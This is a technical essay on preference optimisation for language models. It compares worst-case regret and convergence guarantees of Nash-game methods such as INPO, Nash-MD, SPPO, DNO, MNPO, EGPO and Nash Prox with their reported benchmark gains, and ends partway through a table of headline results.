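# Do worst-case guarantees explain the gains of preference optimisation for language models?

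## Preference training, preference games and regret: the background

Preference optimisation is a stage in the training of language models. The training algorithm receives pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled, and changes the model so that it produces responses like the preferred ones more often. The labels may come from people or from another model that stands in for them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 to infer an objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of from a numerical reward.

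Theory for this kind of training consists largely of worst-case bounds, which limit how far a learner can fall short on any problem that meets some stated assumptions. These bounds match practical results poorly. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with INPO, a method that treats training as a game between policies. Three rounds of training, each on 20,000 prompts, raised the model's win rate from 28.6% to 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model judges responses to 805 prompts. XPO, a reward-based method with a built-in exploration term, reached 40.8%. Yet Nan, Li and colleagues also prove that on some problems INPO fails unless the number of samples grows exponentially as the regularisation weakens. In their experiments, the regularisation was so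 weak that no dataset could reach that number.

Stronger guarantees exist for other algorithms. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential term with their method ENPO. It needs a batch that grows with the cube of the round number, and it must search over exploring policies in every round. For the language-model experiments, they replaced it with a lighter variant that the theorem does not cover. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove low regret without any exploration bonus, but their algorithm fits an explicit model of the preferences and solves the resulting game exactly each round, and INPO does neither. Even for plain reward-based training, Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, remarks that the existing rates "can seem pessimistic relative to their empirical performance".

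### From comparisons to a policy

A language model can be seen as a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good responses, which yields the reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$. They then sample pairs of responses from this policy, collect preference labels, and fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Finally, they train the policy to score highly under the reward model without straying far from the reference policy.

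The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, under which the difference in reward fixes the preference probability. If the reward of $y_1$ exceeds that of $y_2$ by $z$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$, written $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$, is

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

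The last phase maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses that trained it, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The objective has an exact solution,

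$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. Small values of β make the reweighting violent. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. No finite reward, however, can rescue a response to which the reference policy gives no probability at all, and one that it gives almost none will hardly ever turn up in a sample for anyone to label.

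Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. It then fits the policy directly to the labels with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, without a separate reward model. An exact fit to the true preference probabilities gives the same $\pi^*$.

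### Preferences without a reward

The general preference model drops the reward. It is any function $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)+P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)=1$. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case, and cycles are allowed. With no score to maximise, "best" needs another meaning, and Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, take it from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response wins. The regularised version of the game has the value

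$$J_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2)=P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

which player 1 tries to raise and player 2 to lower. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. By symmetry both players use the same policy there, the Nash policy, and its value against itself is one half. No opponent can push it below that. Without the penalty the property reads more simply: the Nash policy wins at least half the time against anyone. Researchers on dueling bandits, an older theory of learning from comparisons, know such a policy as a von Neumann winner.

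A player's best reply to an opponent $\pi_2$ is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(P(y\succ\pi_2\mid x)/\beta)$. This has the same form as the earlier reward-based solution, with the win probability against $\pi_2$ replacing the reward. The Nash policy is its own best reply.

Three responses are enough to show where the two approaches differ. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.9.

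| Response | against A | against B | against C | against an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To match these preferences, a Bradley-Terry reward would have to put A about 2.2 above B, B about 2.2 above C, and C about 2.2 above A. No scores can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero and these add up to 6.6. If labellers see all three pairs equally often, the likeliest scores are equal, and the reward model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning. If they see A and B together twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit puts A about 0.66 above B, with C halfway between. At β = 0.1, and with a reference policy that favours none of the three, the reward-based solution then answers A about 96% of the time, even though the labellers' preferences haven't changed and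 C still beats A nine times in ten. Munos and colleagues point out more generally that a fitted reward depends on the distribution of responses used to fit it, whereas a preference model with enough data and capacity does not.

For the game, let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities that a policy gives to the three responses. Against this policy, A wins with probability $0.5+0.4(p_B-p_C)$, B with $0.5+0.4(p_C-p_A)$, and C with $0.5+0.4(p_A-p_B)$. For no response to win more than half the time, all three brackets must be zero or less. This requires $p_B\le p_C\le p_A\le p_B$, so the three probabilities must be equal. The KL penalty does not change this equilibrium when the reference policy is also an equal mix. When the reference policy favours one response, the equilibrium shifts towards that response, by an amount that shrinks as β falls.

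Such a cycle can appear even if nobody in the population holds circular views. Munos and colleagues construct three types of people, each with a firm preference on one pair of responses and indifferent about the other two pairs. In equal shares, they produce a cycle in which every win has probability 2/3, and the equilibrium again mixes the responses equally. A policy that maximises reward without a penalty puts all its probability on one response when one type is slightly rarer, and on a different response when that type is slightly more common, whereas the equilibrium changes smoothly. With the KL term, the reward-based policy also changes smoothly, though steeply at small β, so the example makes a weaker case against the pipeline that developers actually run.

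### Measuring the shortfall

Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves on an objective and what the best policy would achieve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the objective is regularised reward, and Kang shows that a single policy's regret equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. At β = 0.0025, the value in the INPO run above, a policy with a KL divergence of 4 from the optimum has a regret of only 0.01. Low regret under weak regularisation therefore does not mean that the learner has recovered the optimal distribution. Kang also studies a narrower criterion that ignores the distribution and measures only the reward lost by taking the response that the fitted reward ranks first. A learner can do well on this criterion while its policy is still some way from the optimum.

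In the game the yardstick is an opponent who knows the policy and replies as well as possible. The duality gap of a policy $\pi$, written $\mathrm{gap}(\pi)$, is the highest value of $J_\beta$ that an opponent can reach as player 1 against $\pi$, minus the lowest value that an opponent can force as player 2 against $\pi$. The gap is never negative and is zero only at the Nash policy, as Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*. Without the penalty, the worst opponent for a policy that always answers A is one that always answers C. That opponent wins 0.9 of the time, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Wu and colleagues define the regret of a single policy in this setting as the equilibrium value minus the policy's value against its worst opponent. Here the regret is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is half the gap. Nan and colleagues prove that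 the gap is twice the regret in general.

Regret summed over rounds of learning is defined in two ways. Wu and colleagues add up each policy's shortfall against its own worst opponent. Nan and colleagues, in their main definition, compare the whole sequence of policies with one fixed opponent chosen in hindsight. If a learner plays A, then B, then C, its regret is 1.2 by the first definition but zero by the second, because any fixed opponent wins exactly half the time across the three rounds. A small total by the second definition means only that the average policy, a uniform mixture of all the rounds, is close to the Nash policy. Cai and colleagues sort the game-based methods by whether their guarantees apply to the average policy or the last one. Anyone who trains a language model and ships the final checkpoint wants a guarantee for the last policy.

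Wu and colleagues measure a fixed dataset's coverage by the largest ratio, over all prompts and pairs of responses, of the probability that a target pair of policies produces the pair to the pair's frequency in the data. A large ratio means poor coverage. If the target gives a response probability one half and the sampling policy produces it once in a million draws, the ratio for that response alone is 500,000. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a less strict version based on features of the responses. Their coefficient is the smallest number C such that the features vary, in every direction, at most C times as much under the target policy as under the sampling policy. The learner can use one response to learn about others that share its features, so this number can be far below the raw probability ratio. Kim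 and colleagues also treat coverage as changing during training, because each update changes the policy that supplies the next batch.

Three ways of collecting data differ in where the batch comes from. Offline learning uses a dataset fixed in advance. Online learning gathers new labels as the policy changes, though in practice it does so in a few large batches. On-policy sampling is stricter and draws the compared responses from the policy currently in training. An online method may be only partly on-policy. In both XPO and the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. INPO draws all its responses from the current policy. Nan and colleagues found that INPO outperformed XPO, but the two methods differed in sampling as well as in objective.

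### Computing, learning and scoring

Claims about preference games tend to confuse three questions. The computational question is how many updates an algorithm needs to approach the Nash policy when the preference probabilities are known exactly. Munos and colleagues show that the KL divergence of their algorithm, Nash-MD, from the Nash policy is at most proportional to one over the number of updates. This result does not count preference labels. Wu and colleagues call this the planning problem and distinguish it from the learning problem, in which the preferences are unknown and the number of comparisons the algorithm uses matters. Regret bounds with coverage terms address the learning problem. Nan and colleagues observe that most analyses of game-based methods assume a fixed and known game, so a fast convergence theorem may not establish how much data a training run needs.

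The duality gap also doesn't measure how well the trained model scores on a benchmark. A benchmark compares the policy with a fixed opponent, using a particular judge. For Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks that Nan and colleagues used, the opponent was gpt-4-0314 and the judge was gpt-4o-mini. The duality gap allows any opponent and is defined by the preference oracle that provides the training labels. In those experiments, the oracle was a reward model called Skywork, so a policy could be optimal for Skywork and still score poorly with gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

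The cycle shows how far a win rate and a duality gap can diverge even with a single judge. If the benchmark opponent always answers B, the policy that always answers A wins 90% of the time, while the equal mix, which is the Nash policy, wins 50%. The more exploitable policy scores much higher, so a high win rate for a game-based method is weak evidence that the method is near an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues found that some Nash-MD variants beat a reward-based baseline in summarisation experiments, but the two approaches relied on different learned models, and they declined to claim that either approach was superior.

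### What might explain the gains

A reported gain may reflect the judge's biases, longer answers or random variation between training runs rather than a real improvement. If the gain is real, it may conflict with theory because the bounds are worst-case. Such a bound has to cover the hardest problem that its assumptions allow, and Nan and colleagues need only one such problem to prove that INPO can fail. Ordinary chat prompts, with a reference policy that already answers most of them acceptably, may be very different from that problem.

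That would explain why simple methods work, but not why game-based methods work better than reward-based ones. The explanation closest to the theory is cyclic preferences, which a game can represent but a scalar reward cannot. This explanation requires an oracle whose preferences contain cycles. The labels in the experiments of Nan and colleagues came from a reward model that scores each response separately. Such a model ranks all the responses to a prompt, so its preferences cannot contain cycles.

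Bounded payoffs would help even if preferences were perfectly consistent. Raising a win probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to a player's payoff, but it raises the corresponding Bradley-Terry reward lead from 2.2 to 4.6. Dividing by a small β makes this difference in incentive large, so reward-based training pushes the policy much harder toward near-certain wins.

On-policy sampling does not involve a game. Kim and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model and with large enough batches, plain DPO improves its coverage each round when it trains on its own fresh samples. If on-policy sampling explains the advantage of game-based methods, a reward-based method with the same sampling should achieve most of that advantage.

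Data diversity is the remaining candidate, and the vaguest, since it can refer to prompts, responses, opponent policies or labellers. The regret bounds in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) assume one form of it, that the sampled responses vary enough in every direction of a feature space, which lets a learner do without deliberate exploration. But more variety does not guarantee better results, since XPO performed worse than INPO despite taking its responses from two policies rather than one.

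## What game-theoretic methods change in the training loop

INPO and XPO differed in both objective and sampling, and most published comparisons between game-based and reward-based methods change even more things at once. A fair baseline is iterative DPO, which samples responses from the current policy, has a labeller compare them, runs DPO on the new batch and repeats with fresh prompts. Relative to this loop, a new method may alter six things: the loss, the anchor (the policy or policies that the update must stay close to), the opponent that the policy is rewarded for beating, the source of the compared responses, the labeller, and the number of responses per prompt. Game theory gives reasons for the choice of loss, anchor and opponent. The other three are choices about data that a reward-based method could also make.

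### The update behind the methods

Suppose a learner switched in every round to the best reply against its own current policy. In the three-response cycle of the previous section, at small β, it would go from A to C, from C to B and back to A without settling. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced INPO, points out that such a learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

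Mirror descent avoids this by limiting each move. In round $t$ it picks the policy with the best payoff against the current policy $\pi_t$, minus a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. With the prompt left out of the notation, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\text{step}\cdot P(y\succ\pi_t)\big),$$

where "step" is the step size and $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi_t$. A response that wins 70% of the time gains on one that wins 30% by a factor of 1.5 at step size 1, and by a factor of about 55 at step size 10.

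This version forgets the reference policy after the first round. The regularised game needs a constant pull back towards it, which comes from replacing the first factor with a geometric mixture:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\beta\cdot\text{step}}\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\beta\cdot\text{step}}.$$

Neither formula can be used directly, because rescaling the right-hand side into probabilities requires summing over every possible response. Much of the difference between the published methods is in how they avoid computing that sum.

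### Nash-MD: a weakened opponent

Nash-MD uses the mixture twice. It starts the update from $\tilde\pi_t$ and also measures payoffs against it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\text{step}\cdot P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game also starts from $\tilde\pi_t$. Munos and colleagues show that it differs from the other update only in taking $\pi_t$ itself as the opponent.

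For a language model they replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The algorithm draws $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from the mixture, and a learned pairwise preference model supplies $P(y\succ y')$. The parameters then move along

$$\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\Big(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\Big).$$

A response becomes more likely if its win rate exceeds one half by enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

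Sampling from the mixture is awkward, so Munos and colleagues sample each token using a weighted average of the two models' scores. This gives a different distribution from the mixture over whole responses, and they do not establish how large the difference is. The mixing weight is also another setting to choose, ranging from zero, where the policy is its own opponent, to one, where the opponent is always the reference policy. The procedure is also slow, and Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left Nash-MD out of the language-model comparison in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* after estimating that each configuration would take on the order of a thousand GPU-hours.

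### SPPO and DNO: estimating the win rate

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) works from the plain update, without the pull towards the reference policy. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, place it in a common scheme with its relatives. The loss is a squared error between the change in a response's log-probability and a target:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\text{step}\cdot\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

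The one half replaces the normalising constant, the sum that is hard to compute. A policy wins against itself half the time on average, so for small step sizes the logarithm of the normalising constant is close to half the step size. For large step sizes the logarithm is higher, and the target is off by the difference. The hat marks an estimate, which the algorithm makes by comparing each response with others from the same policy, so it needs several responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the estimate as a heuristic drawn from the dataset, and they designed INPO without one because of the cost and error of such estimates. When they ran SPPO as a baseline, they used a pairwise preference model for the labelling.

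Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) exists in two forms, and the distance between them matters for anyone reading its results. In the exact form, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aim at the same plain update but fit it by classification. For a pair $y_1,y_2$ the policy's prediction is

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\text{step}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\Big]\Big),$$

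and the loss is the cross-entropy between this number and $\sigma\big(P(y_1\succ\pi_t)-P(y_2\succ\pi_t)\big)$. The pairs may come from any policy. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the target always lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

The version that Rosset and colleagues ran on a language model samples several responses from $\pi_t$ and adds one written by GPT-4, which also judges the comparisons. The algorithm ranks the responses by their wins, keeps only pairs with a large margin, and trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss, using $\pi_t$ in place of the reference policy. It returns the policy from the round that did best on validation data.

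The DPO loss sets the target for every retained pair to 1, a value that the target in the exact form never reaches. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and justify it by rescaling the payoffs and discarding pairs with narrow margins. But the loss no longer contains the game's bounded payoff, so that payoff can hardly explain how well the practical algorithm performs. A stronger teacher's answers, a stronger labeller and the filtering of pairs are more obvious explanations.

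### INPO: deriving the loss

INPO keeps the pull towards the reference policy and takes $\pi_t$ as the opponent. In logarithms, its update reads

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y)=(1-\beta\cdot\text{step})\log\pi_t(y)+\beta\cdot\text{step}\,\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y)+\text{step}\cdot P(y\succ\pi_t)-\log Z_t.$$

The constant $Z_t$ contains the sum over all responses. It is the same for every response to a prompt, though, so subtracting the equation for another response $y'$ removes it. Define, for any policy $\pi$,

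$$h_t(\pi;y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-(1-\beta\cdot\text{step})\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}-\beta\cdot\text{step}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y')}.$$

Every term is a log-probability that a model can compute for a given text. The policy that INPO is looking for satisfies

$$h_t(\pi_{t+1};y,y')=\text{step}\cdot\big[P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y'\succ\pi_t)\big],$$

and Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the squared difference between the two sides, over pairs from $\pi_t$, singles out $\pi_{t+1}$.

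The win rates on the right are still unknown. INPO replaces them with a constant. It draws $y$ and $y'$ independently from $\pi_t$, asks the labeller for the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_t(\pi;y_w,y_l)-\tfrac12\,\text{step}\big)^2\Big].$$

A constant can replace the win rate because the labels carry the same information. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely under $\pi_t$, and A beats B nine times in ten. Against the whole policy, A wins 70% of the time and B wins 30%, so the correct log-ratio is 0.4 times the step size. Nine labels in ten set the target to plus half the step size and one sets it to minus half, so the average target is also 0.4 times the step size.

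No set of probabilities can satisfy all the labels in the three-response cycle. Under an equal mix, the least-squares fit leaves the three responses equally likely, which is the equilibrium.

The argument requires both responses to be independent draws from $\pi_t$, and Zhang and colleagues call this sampling crucial to the equivalence. On-policy sampling is therefore part of INPO's game-theoretic method, and an experiment that removes it tests a different update. The derivation also doesn't cover an implementation that draws eight responses and trains on the best and the worst, because the two selected responses are not independent draws from $\pi_t$.

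The choice of labeller also matters, though less visibly. If a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, the effective preference probabilities are 0 and 1, whatever the size of the reward difference. In the example, A would then beat the policy 75% of the time instead of 70%. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO with two labellers, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model. Readers can therefore separate the effect of the labeller from that of the loss, which few papers in this area allow.

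### MNPO: several past policies

Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) starts from a game with $n$ players. Each player's update averages over the other $n-1$:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y)\propto\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\text{step}}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)})\Big).$$

With two identical players this is the plain mirror-descent update again. Training many language models together is expensive, so in the main variant the other players are earlier checkpoints of the same model. Wu, Huang and colleagues give the checkpoint from $j$ rounds back a weight $\lambda_j$ and fit

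$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)}$$

to a target gap, for instance by squared error. INPO corresponds to a weight of $1-\beta\cdot\text{step}$ on $\pi_t$, a weight of $\beta\cdot\text{step}$ on the reference policy and nothing on the rounds between. (In the table where Wu, Huang and colleagues list such special cases, the target given for INPO is $1/(2\beta)$. The derivation above gives half the step size, which is smaller whenever $\beta\cdot\text{step}$ is below 1.)

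The current policy generates both responses in each pair, and the older checkpoints enter the loss only through their log-probabilities. By the averaging argument for INPO, labels on such pairs measure how well a response does against the current policy, and no term measures this for the older checkpoints. With a constant target, the older checkpoints therefore act as extra anchors that slow the policy's movement, and the opponent is the same as in INPO.

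In the experiments, a scalar reward model called ArmoRM labelled the pairs for this variant. The target gap can also encode the size of a reward difference, which brings the reward back into the loss. Wu, Huang and colleagues describe another variant in which every policy has its own reward model, and state that it has no convergence guarantee. They also report that the best settings varied between rounds, and that gradually strengthening the regularisation during training prevented degradation. A fair comparison would give the baseline the same tuning.

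### How near this is to a direct method

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a direct method like DPO, but it uses a squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Its online version samples both responses from the policy being trained. Tiapkin and colleagues compare online IPO with the simplest game algorithm, in which a policy plays against itself and follows the gradient of its regularised win rate.

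Let $p$ be 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if $y'$ wins, and let

$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y')}.$$

For one labelled pair, self-play moves the parameters against

$$\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big)\,\big(\beta\rho-(p-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The online IPO loss for the pair is $\big(\rho-(p-\tfrac12)/\beta\big)^2$, and its gradient is the same product multiplied by $2/\beta$. Earlier work had matched the two methods on average. Tiapkin and colleagues show that they agree pair by pair, up to that constant and the clipping of extreme values. (They print the IPO target as $p/(2\beta)$, which agrees with this if the label is coded as plus or minus one.)

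INPO belongs to the same family. At the start of a round, the policy being trained equals $\pi_t$, and $h_t$ reduces to $\beta\cdot\text{step}\cdot\rho$. The error inside INPO's loss is then the step size times $(\beta\rho-\frac12)$ for a winner and loser, so the first gradient step of each round is an online IPO step. The two methods differ only as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, when INPO's second anchor begins to restrain it. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, regarded INPO as a minor modification of online mirror descent and did not implement it separately.

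DPO with the same sampling is also similar to online IPO, differing mainly in how it treats pairs that the policy already separates well. Online IPO pushes the winner and loser of a pair apart with a force proportional to $\frac12-\beta\rho$, and DPO does so with a force proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta\rho)$. When training begins, ρ is zero for every pair and both methods move in the same direction. At $\beta\rho=0.5$, the IPO force is zero, while the DPO force is still 0.38. At $\beta\rho=2.2$, DPO still pushes the pair apart with a force of 0.10, but IPO pulls it back together with a force of 1.7.

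Munos and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry reward that best fits unlimited pairs from a policy π gives each response its true probability of beating π. This probability rises with the reward, so the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the game's payoff, even when the preferences contain cycles. A round of DPO on fresh pairs, anchored at $\pi_t$, therefore favours the same responses as a round of mirror descent, though by different amounts. In language-model experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues, online DPO narrowly beat online IPO.

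Nash Prox, the method that Tiapkin and colleagues propose, adds one ingredient to online IPO: a target policy whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters. With a weight $\beta_{\rm target}$ on the KL divergence from this policy, and $\lambda=\beta+\beta_{\rm target}$, the loss for a pair is

$$\Big(\ell(y)-\ell(y')-\frac{p-\frac12}{\lambda}\Big)^2,\qquad \ell(y)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}+\frac{\beta_{\rm target}}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm target}(y)}.$$

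Both responses still come from the policy being trained, and a two-billion-parameter pairwise model labels them. Any advantage over online IPO comes from the extra anchor.

EGPO changes both the opponent and the training data. Each round makes a trial update against the current policy $\pi_t$, then returns to $\pi_t$ and makes the real update against the trial policy, so the learner trains against an estimate of the next policy. In its IPO form, the algorithm compares two responses with a third, which comes from the opponent. The first two should be drawn uniformly from all possible responses, but that would produce gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample them at temperature 2 from the ten most likely tokens. The resulting training pairs are much more varied than ordinary samples from the policy, and this alone could affect the outcome.

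### What the convergence theorems promise

Some theorems cover only the average of all the policies from training. Zhou and colleagues say this of SPPO's guarantee, and it is also true of the guarantees for DNO's exact form and for MNPO's $n$-player update. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact DNO round produces a policy that beats its predecessor, but if the policies cycle, this can happen without any overall progress.

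The Nash-MD guarantee concerns the last policy. Besides known preferences, Munos and colleagues assume that each response has its own adjustable probability and that the step size shrinks on a set schedule. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the Nash policy. The constant does not depend on how small the reference policy's probabilities are. A known last-iterate rate for play against $\pi_t$ does depend on them.

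Zhang and colleagues prove two results for INPO's exact update, assuming that no policy along the way departs from the reference policy by more than a fixed log-ratio $B$. The duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The last policy's KL divergence from the Nash policy is at most $32C^2/(\beta^2(T+1))$, where $C$ is the larger of $B\beta$ and 1. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the log-ratio assumption and that it would not be easy to enforce.

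At β = 0.0025, the setting in the experiments of Nan and colleagues, the INPO bound is still above one million after three rounds. Bringing it down to 1 would take about five million rounds. By the same calculation, Nash-MD would need 1.3 million rounds. At β = 0.1 Nash-MD needs only about 800, but that is still far more than three, so the theorems can't explain why three rounds of training help.

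EGPO converges much faster on paper. For the last policy, Zhou and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\le(1-\beta\cdot\text{step})^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\frac{4s^2\log(3N)}{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible responses and $s^2$ bounds the noise in the estimated win rates. The theorem limits the step size to roughly $1/(2N)$. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allow $10^{50}$ responses, so no language-model run could satisfy the condition and still move.

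Tiapkin and colleagues study policies that share parameters, as neural networks do. They prove last-iterate convergence for self-play, and hence for online IPO, if several regularity conditions hold and β exceeds a threshold. Adding an outer loop that anchors each stage to the previous one removes the threshold. The moving average in Nash Prox only approximates this loop.

The bounds for Nash-MD and INPO are on the number of updates, not comparisons, but each update needs the win rates of all responses. Estimating one win rate to within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and the estimate goes out of date when the opponent changes. At step size 100, even an error of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. With β = 0.0025 and $10^{50}$ responses, keeping EGPO's noise term below 0.1 would require about 465,000 comparisons for each response in each update.

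The guarantees in two of the papers do depend on the amount of data. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of a single DNO round by a coverage ratio divided by the number of training pairs, but they take the win rates for those pairs as known. Tiapkin and colleagues show that self-play needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for a single prompt, and $1/\varepsilon^4$ across many prompts, to come within ε of the Nash policy's worst-case value. For ε = 0.01, that is ten thousand and a hundred million comparisons, before constants that may depend on β and the reference policy.

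### A checklist of changed ingredients

The table lists what each method used when its developers trained a language model, where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the current update. Comparing two rows that differ in only one column isolates the effect of that ingredient. DNO and INPO differ in every column, so we can learn almost nothing about either loss from a gap between their published scores. In any paper, it is also worth checking how the final checkpoint was chosen and how much each method was tuned.

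| Method | Loss | Anchor | Opponent | Source of responses | Labeller | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (baseline) | Bradley-Terry likelihood | $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | none | $\pi_t$ | reward model or pairwise model | two or more |
| Nash-MD | policy gradient on win probability | $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | mixture of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | one from $\pi_t$, one from the mixture | pairwise model | two |
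| SPPO | squared error to an estimated win rate | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | pairwise model (runs by Zhang and colleagues) | several |
| DNO, practical form | DPO loss on large-margin pairs | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ and GPT-4 | $\pi_t$ and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | several, plus one from GPT-4 |
| INPO | squared error to half the step size | $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | reward model or pairwise model | two in the derivation |
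| MNPO, past checkpoints | distance to a target gap | weighted past policies | $\pi_t$ in effect | $\pi_t$ | reward model | two in the derivation |
| EGPO | IPO loss, applied twice per round | $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | $\pi_t$, then the trial policy | high-temperature samples, plus one from the opponent | fine-tuned classifier | three |
| Nash Prox | IPO loss | $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and a moving average | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | pairwise model | two |

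## Checking that a reported gain is real

A reported gain may come from chance, judge bias, longer answers, or a baseline that received less tuning or compute than the new method. A reader has to rule these out before crediting the gain to cyclic preferences or bounded payoffs.

### The headline results

The table gives the main comparison from four papers. The four methods in the first column each ran for three rounds, while the offline DPO baseline trained for four epochs on a fixed dataset. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for answer length. DENPO is the variant of ENPO that Nan and colleagues ran on a language model.

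| Method | Base model | Prompts | Labeller | Judge | Baseline score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Orca-2.5 (7B) | about 20,000 a round | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 19.5 (offline DPO) | 22.6 |
| INPO | fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 20,000 a round | pairwise model | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.5 (iterative DPO) | 42.6 |
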